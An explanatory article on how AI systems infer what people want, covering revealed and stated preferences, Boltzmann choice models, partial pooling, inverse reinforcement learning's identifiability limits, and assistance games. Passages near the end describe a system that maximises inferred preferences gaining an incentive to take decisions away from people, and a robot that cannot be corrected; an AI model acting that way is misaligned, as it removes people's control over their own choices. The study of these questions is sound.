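# Inferring what people want: models of individuals and population-level information

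## What it means to infer what people want

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from their behaviour, their answers to questions, and what they and others have written. Economists have inferred people's tastes from their purchases since the 1930s. AI systems now infer preferences whenever a feed picks the next video or a chatbot settles how to answer a question. A short request often provides too little evidence, because two people can use the same words and want different answers.

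*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) reports one chatbot's answer to the question of how to lose weight without joining a gym or paying for a diet plan. The chatbot recommended eating a little less, walking more, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist every two weeks. Most healthy adults could follow that advice safely. But the paper also considers a hypothetical user, Aisha, who is 17 and has only recently regained weight after anorexia. For her, weighing, measuring and cutting calories can bring the illness back. The chatbot did advise anyone with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end of its answer. A second language model, acting as judge, rated the answer's safety 5 out of 7 when given no information about the user, and between 2 and 3 when given Aisha's profile.

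The message doesn't give either reader's age or medical history. If Aisha had mentioned her therapy in earlier conversations, a system could use them to build an individual model, meaning a model fitted to one person's data and used to predict or serve that person. Otherwise, it could use population-level information, which is what researchers know about a group as a whole. Some teenagers who ask about weight loss have had an eating disorder, and that alone might justify asking a question before giving any calorie target.

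Real chat histories suggest that the personal information often exists. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, the user had already disclosed something relevant in an earlier chat. A language model scored the risk of each of these conversations with and without the earlier disclosures. About a quarter of those scored low-risk without the disclosures were scored high-risk with them, and scores for fitness advice changed most. The size of the effect is uncertain because the participants were paid crowdworkers and the scores are a model's judgments of risk rather than records of harm.

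### Preference, welfare and considered values

Aisha may want something that isn't safe for her. When she asked how to lose weight, she expressed a preference for being thinner over staying as she is. Losing weight would probably damage her welfare, which is how well her life goes. Her considered values are what she would endorse after reflection and with accurate information, and they might well include staying out of hospital. A system that helps her lose weight could therefore satisfy her preference while harming her welfare and going against her considered values.

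False beliefs make the three differ in adults too. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the case of someone who smokes only because he wrongly believes it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke. Generosity can have a similar effect for better reasons, as when a parent prefers an option that is worse for the parent but better for the child.

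Even the bare preference can be hard to pin down, because the two ordinary ways of finding it out can give different answers. An observer infers a revealed preference from what someone does, while a stated preference is what the person reports when asked. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002) compared the two directly in *Defined Contribution Pensions*. In January 2001 they surveyed employees of a large US food company about their workplace pension accounts, received 195 usable replies, and matched these to the company's contribution records. Out of every 100 employees, 68 said they were saving too little. Of those 68, 24 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, and three of them did so within four months.

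Employees who said they saved too little did contribute less than those who thought their rate was about right (5.8% of pay versus 9.0%), so their replies had some basis. Yet an observer with only the records would conclude that nearly all of those who wanted to save more were content. Choi and colleagues concede that it is unclear what people mean when they say they save too little, so the survey doesn't settle what they want either.

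The records are no safer a guide, because people's behaviour depends on how a choice is set up. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, report on four companies that changed how new staff joined the pension plan. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When they were enrolled automatically, with the option to leave, 86% to 96% were. The default is unlikely to have changed what half the workforce wanted from retirement.

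The same paper shows how someone can sincerely plan to do something and never do it. Suppose a worker counts anything later than today at half its value, and a task takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units a little later. Months ahead, both are in the future, so the effort counts as 2 and the benefit as 3, and the task seems worthwhile. On the day itself, the effort counts as 4 and the benefit still counts as 3, so the worker puts the task off. The worker has two conflicting revealed preferences, and we cannot tell from data on choices which one deserves respect.

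### Are preferences the right target?

Much of the work on making AI systems do what people want treats satisfying preferences as the goal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach preferentist and argue that it has the wrong goal. A preference is a ranking of options without the reasons for it. People construct their rankings from reasons and values, so a system that has only the rankings has little basis for predicting what they would endorse among options they have never faced. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the people rating answers from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but training reduced their feedback to a single score.

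Sometimes a person may have no ranking of their options to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equal. A utility function ranks them regardless, because it assigns every option a number. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. Some of those choices could come from the lack of a ranking and some from carelessness.

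Preferences also change. One repair is to aim at informed preferences, what people would want if they knew more. This works for the smoker but not for someone whose tastes drift or who deliberately takes up a new way of life, because neither their earlier nor their later wants are better informed. The system may even cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they come to want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore hold an AI assistant to the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate. Such an assistant respects a person's values, admits its uncertainty about them and leaves hard choices to the person.

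The usual reply is that preferences can be evidence of what is good for people, even if satisfying them is not the goal. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, accept that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, but maintain that preferences still indicate what is good for people when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Sarch (2015) objects that no one has yet shown that preferences are reliable enough evidence, or at least the best available.

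That reliability surely varies with the decision. Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which choices are a poor guide to a person's real interests: the person accepts a default, the problem is complex, they have little experience of it, someone is marketing to them, or the benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Choosing a pension can involve all five, while choosing an ice cream involves hardly any. Aisha's request fails Hausman and McPherson's second condition, since her illness distorts her judgement about the very thing she is asking about.

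Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this reply. They write that preferences "can serve as proxies for our values", and that an assistant built to their ideal would still have to learn each user's preferences. But it would use its estimate of what Aisha wants as one input to a decision about how to help her, whereas a preferentist system would simply maximise the satisfaction of her estimated preferences.

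### Whom to model, and from what evidence

Anyone building a system to make such estimates must choose whether to model a single person or a population, and what evidence to use. Behaviour is plentiful and easy to collect, but it has all the problems of the pension records. Interaction, in which the system asks and the person answers or corrects it, can directly address the point in doubt, but it takes the person's time. Documents such as letters, posts and survey archives can provide evidence about people who are not available to ask, though few of their writers had the present question in mind.

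Eight applications cover most of the combinations.

| Application | How it works | Unit modelled | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Infers a person's goals from their actions | One person | Behaviour |
| Assistance games | A machine learns a person's goals while working with them | One person | Interaction |
| Social media feeds | Rank posts by predicted response | Each user, with the help of millions of others | Behaviour |
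| Reward models | Neural networks learn from human judgements to score a chatbot's answers | Usually the raters as a group | Interaction |
| Public input | Members of the public propose or vote on rules for AI | A population | Interaction |
| Simulated survey respondents | Language models answer as a described person would | Usually a population | Documents |
| Digital twins | Language models answer as one real person, using detailed data about them | One person | Interaction and documents |
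| Predictors of patients' choices | Estimate what a patient who cannot speak would choose | One patient, often through similar people | Surveys and documents |

### From wants to choices

Reading wants from behaviour takes a choice model, an assumption about how what a person wants produces what they do, mistakes included. The most common one in AI research bears the name Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics:

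P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

Here U(a) is how much the person wants what they expect from option a, and P(a) is the probability that they choose it. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options turns it into probabilities. β measures how closely choices follow wants. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, they make fewer mistakes, and in the limit they always take the best option. If someone choosing between tea and coffee wants tea more by one unit, they choose tea 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

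The probability of each choice depends only on β multiplied by the difference in U. A person with β = 2 and half a unit's preference for tea also picks it 73% of the time, so an observer cannot tell a careful person with mild wants from a careless one with stronger wants. This is one case of the general result that behaviour alone underdetermines what people want.

A more practical weakness is that the formula treats mistakes as random slips. For any β above zero, it assumes that people more often choose the option they want more. Of every 24 pension savers who planned to raise their contributions, 21 did nothing. Those are odds of seven to one, which at β = 1 imply that a typical planner wanted to leave contributions alone more than to raise them, by about 1.9 units. If procrastination is the real cause, this result has the wrong sign, and records on ten thousand more employees would only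 make it look more certain. This kind of error in the choice model is called misspecification, and it makes the inferred wants wrong however much data there is.

Modelling people's mistakes matters most for systems meant to do better than the people they learn from. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay on learning goals from human behaviour, contrasts this goal with imitation, which at best matches human performance. Its author adds in the discussion below the essay that a system needs a good model of human mistakes to exceed that level. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour one candidate, which assumes that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A system built on that assumption would give more weight to decisions that someone had thought over at length.

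### Between one person and everyone

Random slips, unlike procrastination, tend to cancel out across people. Beshears and colleagues, in a passage reproduced in Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008), write that when similar people make noisy decisions, their combined behaviour can show what they prefer even though no single decision does. This assumes that the people are similar, but people differ, and an average over them does not describe any particular person.

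Statisticians handle this with partial pooling, which estimates a person's preference as a weighted mix of their own data and the group's average. The weight on the person's own data is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ² is the variance between people, σ² is the noise in one answer and n is the number of answers. The group's average gets the rest, 1 − w.

Suppose a health chatbot asks users how much detail they want about risks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The population mean is 60, and one user's answers average 80. People differ with variance τ² = 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points), and each answer has noise with variance σ² = 400 (a standard deviation of 20 points). After one answer, the weight on the user's answer is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64. The table below shows how the estimate rises if the user's answers keep averaging 80. Its last three columns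 give each method's typical error across many users (the square root of the mean squared error).

| Answers | Weight on own data | Estimate | Error, population mean only | Error, own answers only | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 64 | 10 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 78 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

With no answers, the estimate is the population mean, and it approaches the person's own mean as answers accumulate. Individual models and population-level information are the two ends of one scale, and the amount and quality of the personal data determine where on that scale the estimate should fall. With a single answer, a system that ignored the user would do better on average than one that relied only on that answer, with 10 points of error against 20. The two systems have equal error at n = σ²/τ², which is four answers here. If people differed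 less, it would take more answers to reach that point, such as sixteen when τ² = 25.

Partial pooling reduces only noise. If a question's wording raises every reply by 10 points, the estimate will be 10 points too high, and collecting more answers will make it more stable but won't remove the error. The estimate also depends on which group's average it is pulled toward. For Aisha, the mean for teenagers recovering from anorexia is a much better starting point than the mean for everyone who asks about dieting, but a system has to know something about her to choose between them. A language model can supply a starting estimate for quite narrow groups because it has been trained on a great deal of what people write about themselves.

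Using population-level information makes estimates less accurate for people far from the average, though it makes them more accurate for everyone else. A user whose true preference is 95 gets an estimate of about 67 after one answer, and still only about 91 or 92 after thirty-six.

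## Inferring one person's goals from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how desirable it is. The program then learns by trial and error how to earn as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem mathematically and gave three algorithms for it.

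How much it matters if the inferred reward function is wrong depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a skilled driver needs only a reward function that produces good driving. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. An assistant for a dieter has to infer what the dieter actually wants, because if it copied what the dieter does in the evenings, it would copy the lapses too.

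### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell describe a person's surroundings as a set of states. In each state the person takes an action, which leads to other states with known probabilities. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a discount rate just below 1. Label whatever action the person takes in each state a₁. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving between states under that action, Pₐ the same table for an alternative action a, and R the list of rewards attached to the states. The person's behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

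(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state onwards. So a₁ must lead to states that are, on average, at least as good as those any other action would lead to.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero, so the condition holds for any behaviour. Someone who wants nothing does equally well whatever they do. A reward that is the same in every state satisfies the condition for the same reason.

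Ng and Russell therefore also required the reward to separate good behaviour clearly from bad, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. They looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin, which rules out the zero reward because it scores all behaviour equally. Later researchers mostly switched to the Boltzmann model, under which the zero reward predicts random behaviour and so is a poor fit for anyone whose behaviour has a pattern.

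If people choose as the Boltzmann model assumes, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that any two rewards that produce the same Boltzmann choices in an environment also rank all possible ways of behaving in it identically. Identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data could single out one answer, then depends on whether the observer knows how the person's wants lead to choices.

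### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without knowing this. They use the word planner for whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour, including every habit, bias and gap in reasoning. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

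p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and must infer both p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up.

Now take a dieter who eats cake whenever there is some in the house. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
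| The dieter is rational and wants cake | Takes the action with the highest reward | Eating 1, declining 0 | Keep cake in the house |
| The dieter is self-defeating and does not want cake | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Eating −1, declining 0 | Keep cake out of the house |
| The dieter eats from habit | Eats cake whatever the reward | Any, including zero | Depends on the reward, which the behaviour does not reveal |

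Watching for longer doesn't help distinguish the three explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. The habit planner alone is enough to prove the general theorem. For any behaviour and any reward function, a planner that ignores the reward can produce that behaviour, so observation alone can't rule out any reward function.

The potential loss is large. An assistant's loss under a reward function is its shortfall from the best it could have done. Its losses under any reward function and that function's exact opposite always add up to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Whatever the assistant does for the dieter, its loss is therefore at least half of the worst possible one under some reward function consistent with everything it has seen.

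### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify the right planner-reward pair by choosing the simplest one that fits the behaviour, as scientists often do with theories that fit the same data. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward gives the behaviour π, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The habit explanation is barely longer than that minimum, because it adds only "do this whatever the reward" and "the reward is zero" to the behaviour. The explanations in the other two rows of the table are almost as short, since their rewards can also be derived directly from the behaviour.

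Simplicity also doesn't settle whether a person wants something or its opposite. Suppose the dieter wants to lose weight but has little resistance in the evening. We can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The new pair of planner and reward predicts the same behaviour, and its program is only two minus signs longer. A preference for short programs therefore gives us almost no reason to favour what the dieter wants over its opposite.

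The true pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it must also record where the person goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An accurate description of those people would have to include the size of the effect for each product and mark it as a mistake. The claim that the true pair is longer is a conjecture, which the paper supports with examples. The earlier steps are proven, but the proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the true pair a very short description.

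Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work. The habit explanation remains just as simple if the measure counts running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three rows of the table, but it would still allow a mixture, such as a dieter who acts from habit on weekdays and rationally at weekends.

People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. An AI system would also need such assumptions, and the practical issue is how accurate they have to be.

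### How wrong the choice model can be

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard choice model tolerates. The strictest model assumes that people always act optimally, and it tolerates no error. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model will correctly identify the best actions as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often, even if the person's mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

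That covers a careful person with occasional lapses, but not people whose usual action is a mistake, such as a dieter who eats cake most evenings but would rather not, or a pension saver who procrastinates.

Identifying the best action may not be enough, because an assistant that can't deliver someone's favourite option needs to know which one they would like next best. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred ranking of every way of behaving stays correct under only one kind of error, a wrong value for β, which just rescales the inferred wants. The rescaling is harmless while the system serves one person, but it would matter if the system had to compare how strongly two people want the same thing.

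Errors in the discount rate, γ, matter much more. None of the standard models guarantees the right answer if the observer is wrong about γ or about where actions lead. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct γ need not give a nearly correct reward, although Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all behaviour identically, to 1, where they are opposites. Any error in γ, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which the inferred reward has little to do with the true one. The same is true of small errors about where actions lead.

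Suppose, for example, that a task takes a worker 100 units of effort now and brings a benefit of 106 units in a year, and that the worker values next year's benefits at 0.95 of their full value. The task is then worth 0.95 × 106 − 100 = 0.7 units to the worker, who at β = 1 accepts it about 67% of the time. An observer who knows the effort required but assumes a discount factor of 0.90 will infer a benefit of about 111.9 units, because 0.90 × 111.9 − 100 is also about 0.7. The two errors cancel, so the observer predicts the worker's choices about this task perfectly. But if the same benefit were available immediately for 110 units of effort, the observer's system would recommend accepting, for an expected gain of 1.9 units, and the worker would lose 4.

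The choice depended on a small difference between two large quantities, and any error in γ is multiplied by the large quantities. If the task had cost 10,000 units, an error of one thousandth in γ would have shifted the estimated benefit by about 11 units. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary by far more than one thousandth.

Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward, for the Boltzmann model and any other in which behaviour changes smoothly with wants. Someone who barely prefers tea to coffee acts almost exactly like someone who barely prefers coffee, so a few unrepresentative mornings can reverse the conclusion. Their measure ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts the reversal as a total error, even though someone who barely prefers tea loses little by being served coffee. They acknowledge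 that the measure is demanding and that looser ones might allow some guarantees. All of these results describe worst cases, not how often inference goes badly wrong in practice. Restricting the possible rewards can remove some of the worst cases, provided that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

### Building temptation into the model

One way to keep the ordinary choice model from misreading habitual mistakes is to include those mistakes in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation and false beliefs. Its simulated people value a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means less patience. Unlike a constant discount factor γ, this formula can make a person's plans change as a reward gets closer.

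Suppose that k = 1, and someone values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. The café is five steps away, and the doughnut shop is on the way there, three steps from the start. At the start, the doughnut's discounted value is 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal's is 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so the person sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut's value is 6 and the meal's, two steps away, is 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the person goes into the shop. Evans and colleagues use "naive" for someone who doesn't foresee this change. A "sophisticated" person foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

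Taking the longer route suggests that someone prefers the café but is tempted by doughnuts. Someone who preferred doughnuts would have no reason to take it, and someone who preferred the café but felt no temptation would have walked straight past the doughnut shop. In one test, a character ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by the long route. The researchers' program evaluated many combinations of preference, belief and impatience, and estimated a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café. A model that left out temptation inferred that the character preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

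Evans and colleagues then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought that the character preferred the café, which is hardly a majority given the margin of error of 7 points. Their agreement with the program suggests that the evidence was ambiguous for both. Because the character was invented, the test measures how well the program matches human judgement, not whether either was right. When people had already seen the character go to the café, they gave temptation the highest ratings as an explanation for ending up at the doughnut shop. Without that history, most explanations involved a false belief ("He did not know there was a closer location") or a preference for one shop over another.

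With the right model, an observer can even learn more from a person's behaviour because the person is irrational. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper, gives an example with two prizes near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize they value more, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize they value more. According to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), it is also easier to learn how someone trades one kind of mistake against another when their decisions are less certain. For example, a doctor's decisions in doubtful cases reveal much more about how they weigh a missed illness against needless treatment than their decision to treat an obviously ill patient.

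*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) extends the approach to memory. It simulated people who had to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching exit. A person with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the exit. One who forgets 70% of the time goes back to check, and one who remembers nothing skips the room and guesses. From at most 100 steps, the paper's program accurately recovered how forgetful each simulated person was. An assistant could use this estimate to decide between giving a forgetful user a small reminder and telling them where to go. But the program was given the person's goal, the layout and the general form of the memory failure. It therefore inferred the planner with the reward known, whereas the theorem applies when both are unknown.

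### Using people's own judgements of their mistakes

Models like these need a source for the assumption that eating the doughnut was a lapse. In the online essay *Three anchorings: number, attitude and taste*, Armstrong proposes getting it from people's mental models of themselves and each other. If the dieter thinks "I'll regret this" while cutting a slice, that thought provides evidence about what the dieter wants that the eating alone doesn't. Armstrong's larger programme would combine many such judgements from one person into a single reward function for that person.

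Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show why observing a person's reasoning could help us infer their goals. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money, and have concluded from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has a better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner, we would know which goal she had.

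For a computer program, this might only require reading the code, assuming that a variable named something like "cards" really does stand for the cards, but nobody has labelled the parts of Alice's brain. *What are biases, anyway?*, an online essay from the same line of work, describes another obstacle. The word "bias" covers such different things that none of the essay's toy models of a biased person seems to apply generally, so a single correction is unlikely to be enough to infer what people want from their behaviour.

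People's judgements about mistakes also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle. Some people in the second study changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. Armstrong's programme would therefore need a way to decide whether to trust the judgements the dieter makes in the kitchen or those made at the doctor's. That decision is also a normative assumption, but the dieter could inspect and dispute it more easily than an assumption about the shape of a discount curve.

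### Learning the mistakes from data

Another possibility is to let a neural network learn the planner, so that nobody has to guess in advance which biases a person has. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated people who moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some acted optimally, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. Half of them also made random slips. For each person the network had 8,000 demonstrations on different grids, all showing the same bias.

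The theorem rules out learning both the planner and the rewards without any assumptions, so the researchers tried two. In one version, the network was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the grids, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, it was given no rewards, but its planner started out rational and was then adjusted. The score was the share of the available reward that a system would collect by acting on the inferred rewards. Averaged over all the simulated people, the first version scored 89.5% and the second 86.4%. The same type of network scored 79.7% when choices were assumed to be Boltzmann and 67.0% when they were assumed to be optimal.

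Shah and colleagues were nonetheless cautious, because a neural network is an imprecise planner. For a person with no bias, an exact rational planner scored 98.1% and the learned planners scored about 10 points less, a bigger loss than the gain from learning the biases. Their full results favour learning a little more. The exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9% for biased people who made no random slips, but below 10% for some of those who did, and its overall average was 71.9%.

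Their results for the unbiased person also show the theorem at work.

| Method | Reward collected | Actions predicted correctly on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network that starts as a rational planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network with no rational starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network with no assumption of rationality was the best at predicting what the person would do next, but its inferences about what the person wanted were almost worthless. The exact planner did poorly in the last column partly because some situations had several equally good actions, and a correct model can easily pick a different one from the person. Still, predicting well what we can observe doesn't show that a model has correctly inferred what we can't, as Steinhardt and Evans also argue in an essay on misspecification. A company that tests its models of a user only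 by how well they predict the user's next click would choose the network in the bottom row, despite its poor inferences about what the person wants.

### Reading one person with the help of others

Few real people will supply 8,000 demonstrations of the same bias. Steinhardt and Evans worry that short-term data on each person, if that is all we have, may not show whether someone regrets or reverses a choice. The natural solution is to learn about mistakes from many people and apply what is learned to one person. Shah and colleagues didn't test this, because their network learned about each simulated person separately.

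The pension records that Beshears and colleagues collected show how other people's data can help us interpret one person's behaviour. Take membership as 35% when new staff had to sign up and 90% when enrolment was automatic. Suppose that the two groups wanted the same things, and that nobody joins only because the default is to stay out. Then of every 100 workers, 35 join under either arrangement, 10 stay out under either, and 55 go along with the default. A worker who had to sign up and didn't is therefore one of 65, of whom 55 (85%) would have been in the plan if the company had enrolled them. So her inaction is only weak evidence that she doesn't want a pension. We couldn't learn this from her record alone, because she faced only one default.

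The theorem still holds if we observe more behaviour, even from a whole population. If we reverse the sign of everyone's reward and adjust everyone's planner to match, the population's behaviour stays the same. To say that the 55 workers made a mistake by staying out, rather than by staying in, we need a different kind of population-level information, such as the fact that most people would rather not be poor in old age. Shah and colleagues rely on such knowledge when they assume that some rewards are already known. They justify the assumption by our strong expectations about what people are trying to achieve, which come from our knowledge of people in general.

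*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that builds in this dependence on others. The method learns from a whole society what values such as achievement or benevolence amount to in practice, with one reward function for each value. It then groups people with similar priorities and learns how much weight each group gives each value. A person's reward is the sum of the value rewards, using their group's weights. The method learns from people's comparisons of courses of action, because a system that only watches good behaviour may learn to recognise the best option without being able to rank the rest. So far the researchers have tested it only in two simulated environments. It also assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means, which is more plausible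 within medicine, their example, than across a whole country.

An assistant can also go wrong by assuming that a particular person is making a common mistake. Ten of the 65 workers who didn't sign up would have stayed out under either default, and an assistant that treated all 65 as procrastinators would enrol those ten against their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a more serious version of the problem, in which a system that maximises an irrational person's inferred preferences has an incentive to take decisions away from them. This incentive grows as the system's estimate of their irrationality rises. The assistant can't tell from a worker's behaviour alone which group she belongs to, but it could often find out by asking her whether she wants a pension.

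## Learning by working with one person: assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes a person who acts as if they were alone. In an assistance game, the two work together, so the person can explain, answer questions and correct mistakes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the assistance game as a two-player game in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows.

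The reward at each step is

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the machine's action, and θ stands for what the person wants. Before play starts, θ is drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know, and only the person sees the result. At each step, both players act and see what the other did. The machine then updates its distribution by raising the probability of any θ that would have made the person's action likely, so it still needs a choice model. Its starting distribution is population-level information, and each update makes it more of an individual model.

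The machine always aims to get reward for the person. If someone makes coffee every morning, the machine should learn to bring them coffee rather than get coffee for itself. Since it can't serve the person well without knowing θ, it has a reason to ask questions or wait for approval, and nobody has to program those behaviors in separately.

### Why the person should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

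Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a machine that assumes it is watching such an expert would infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. Making one of each gives a higher total for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55.

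Someone who knows that a machine is learning from them should sometimes do the task less well to show more of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation, with 500 random reward functions on a grid. An expert, who just did the task as well as possible, went straight to the best spot and stayed there. A teacher, who was trying to show the machine what to value, visited the other good areas too. The machine did better on every measure after the teacher's demonstrations.

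A robot can be impossible to correct if it doesn't allow for the possibility that a person's actions are meant to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with an example where a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot gives the first goal a probability of 25%, but that is the person's goal, and the person puts a block at the side. The robot interprets this move as if the person were ignoring it. Someone ignoring the robot would always make this move if they had the first goal, and half the time if they had the second, so the probability of the first goal rises only to 40% and the robot puts the last block on top. Starting on top would also have been wrong, so the person can't get the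 right structure. This happens whenever the starting probability of the first goal is below a third.

A robot that expects teaching interprets the same move differently. Someone with the other goal could have made it clear by starting on top, so a block at the side identifies the first goal, as long as the person reliably picks the clearer move. The proof covers only games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. Expecting teaching can also be a mistake, because a person who wants the other structure and isn't thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then finish the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge others' worries about this sensitivity, but argue that a robot that expects teaching at least gives the person more control over the outcome.

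### When a question is worth its cost

Often the person doesn't need to signal, because the machine can ask. Take the worker who didn't sign up for her company's pension. Suppose there is an 85% chance that she wants one, and that enrolling her is worth 10 units if she does and −20 if she doesn't.

Enrolling her without asking is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5 units on average. If the assistant asks first and she answers correctly, it enrols her only when she wants a pension, which is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 units on average. Asking therefore adds 3 units, so the assistant should ask if the interruption does her less than 3 units of harm. In general, if p is the probability that she wants a pension, a reliable answer is worth the smaller of 10p, the expected benefit she could miss, and 20(1 − p), the expected harm she could suffer.

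| Probability that she wants a pension | Best action without asking | Value of a reliable answer | Value of an answer that is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Leave her out | 5 | 3.5 |
| 85% | Enrol her | 3 | 1.85 |
| 98% | Enrol her | 0.4 | 0 |

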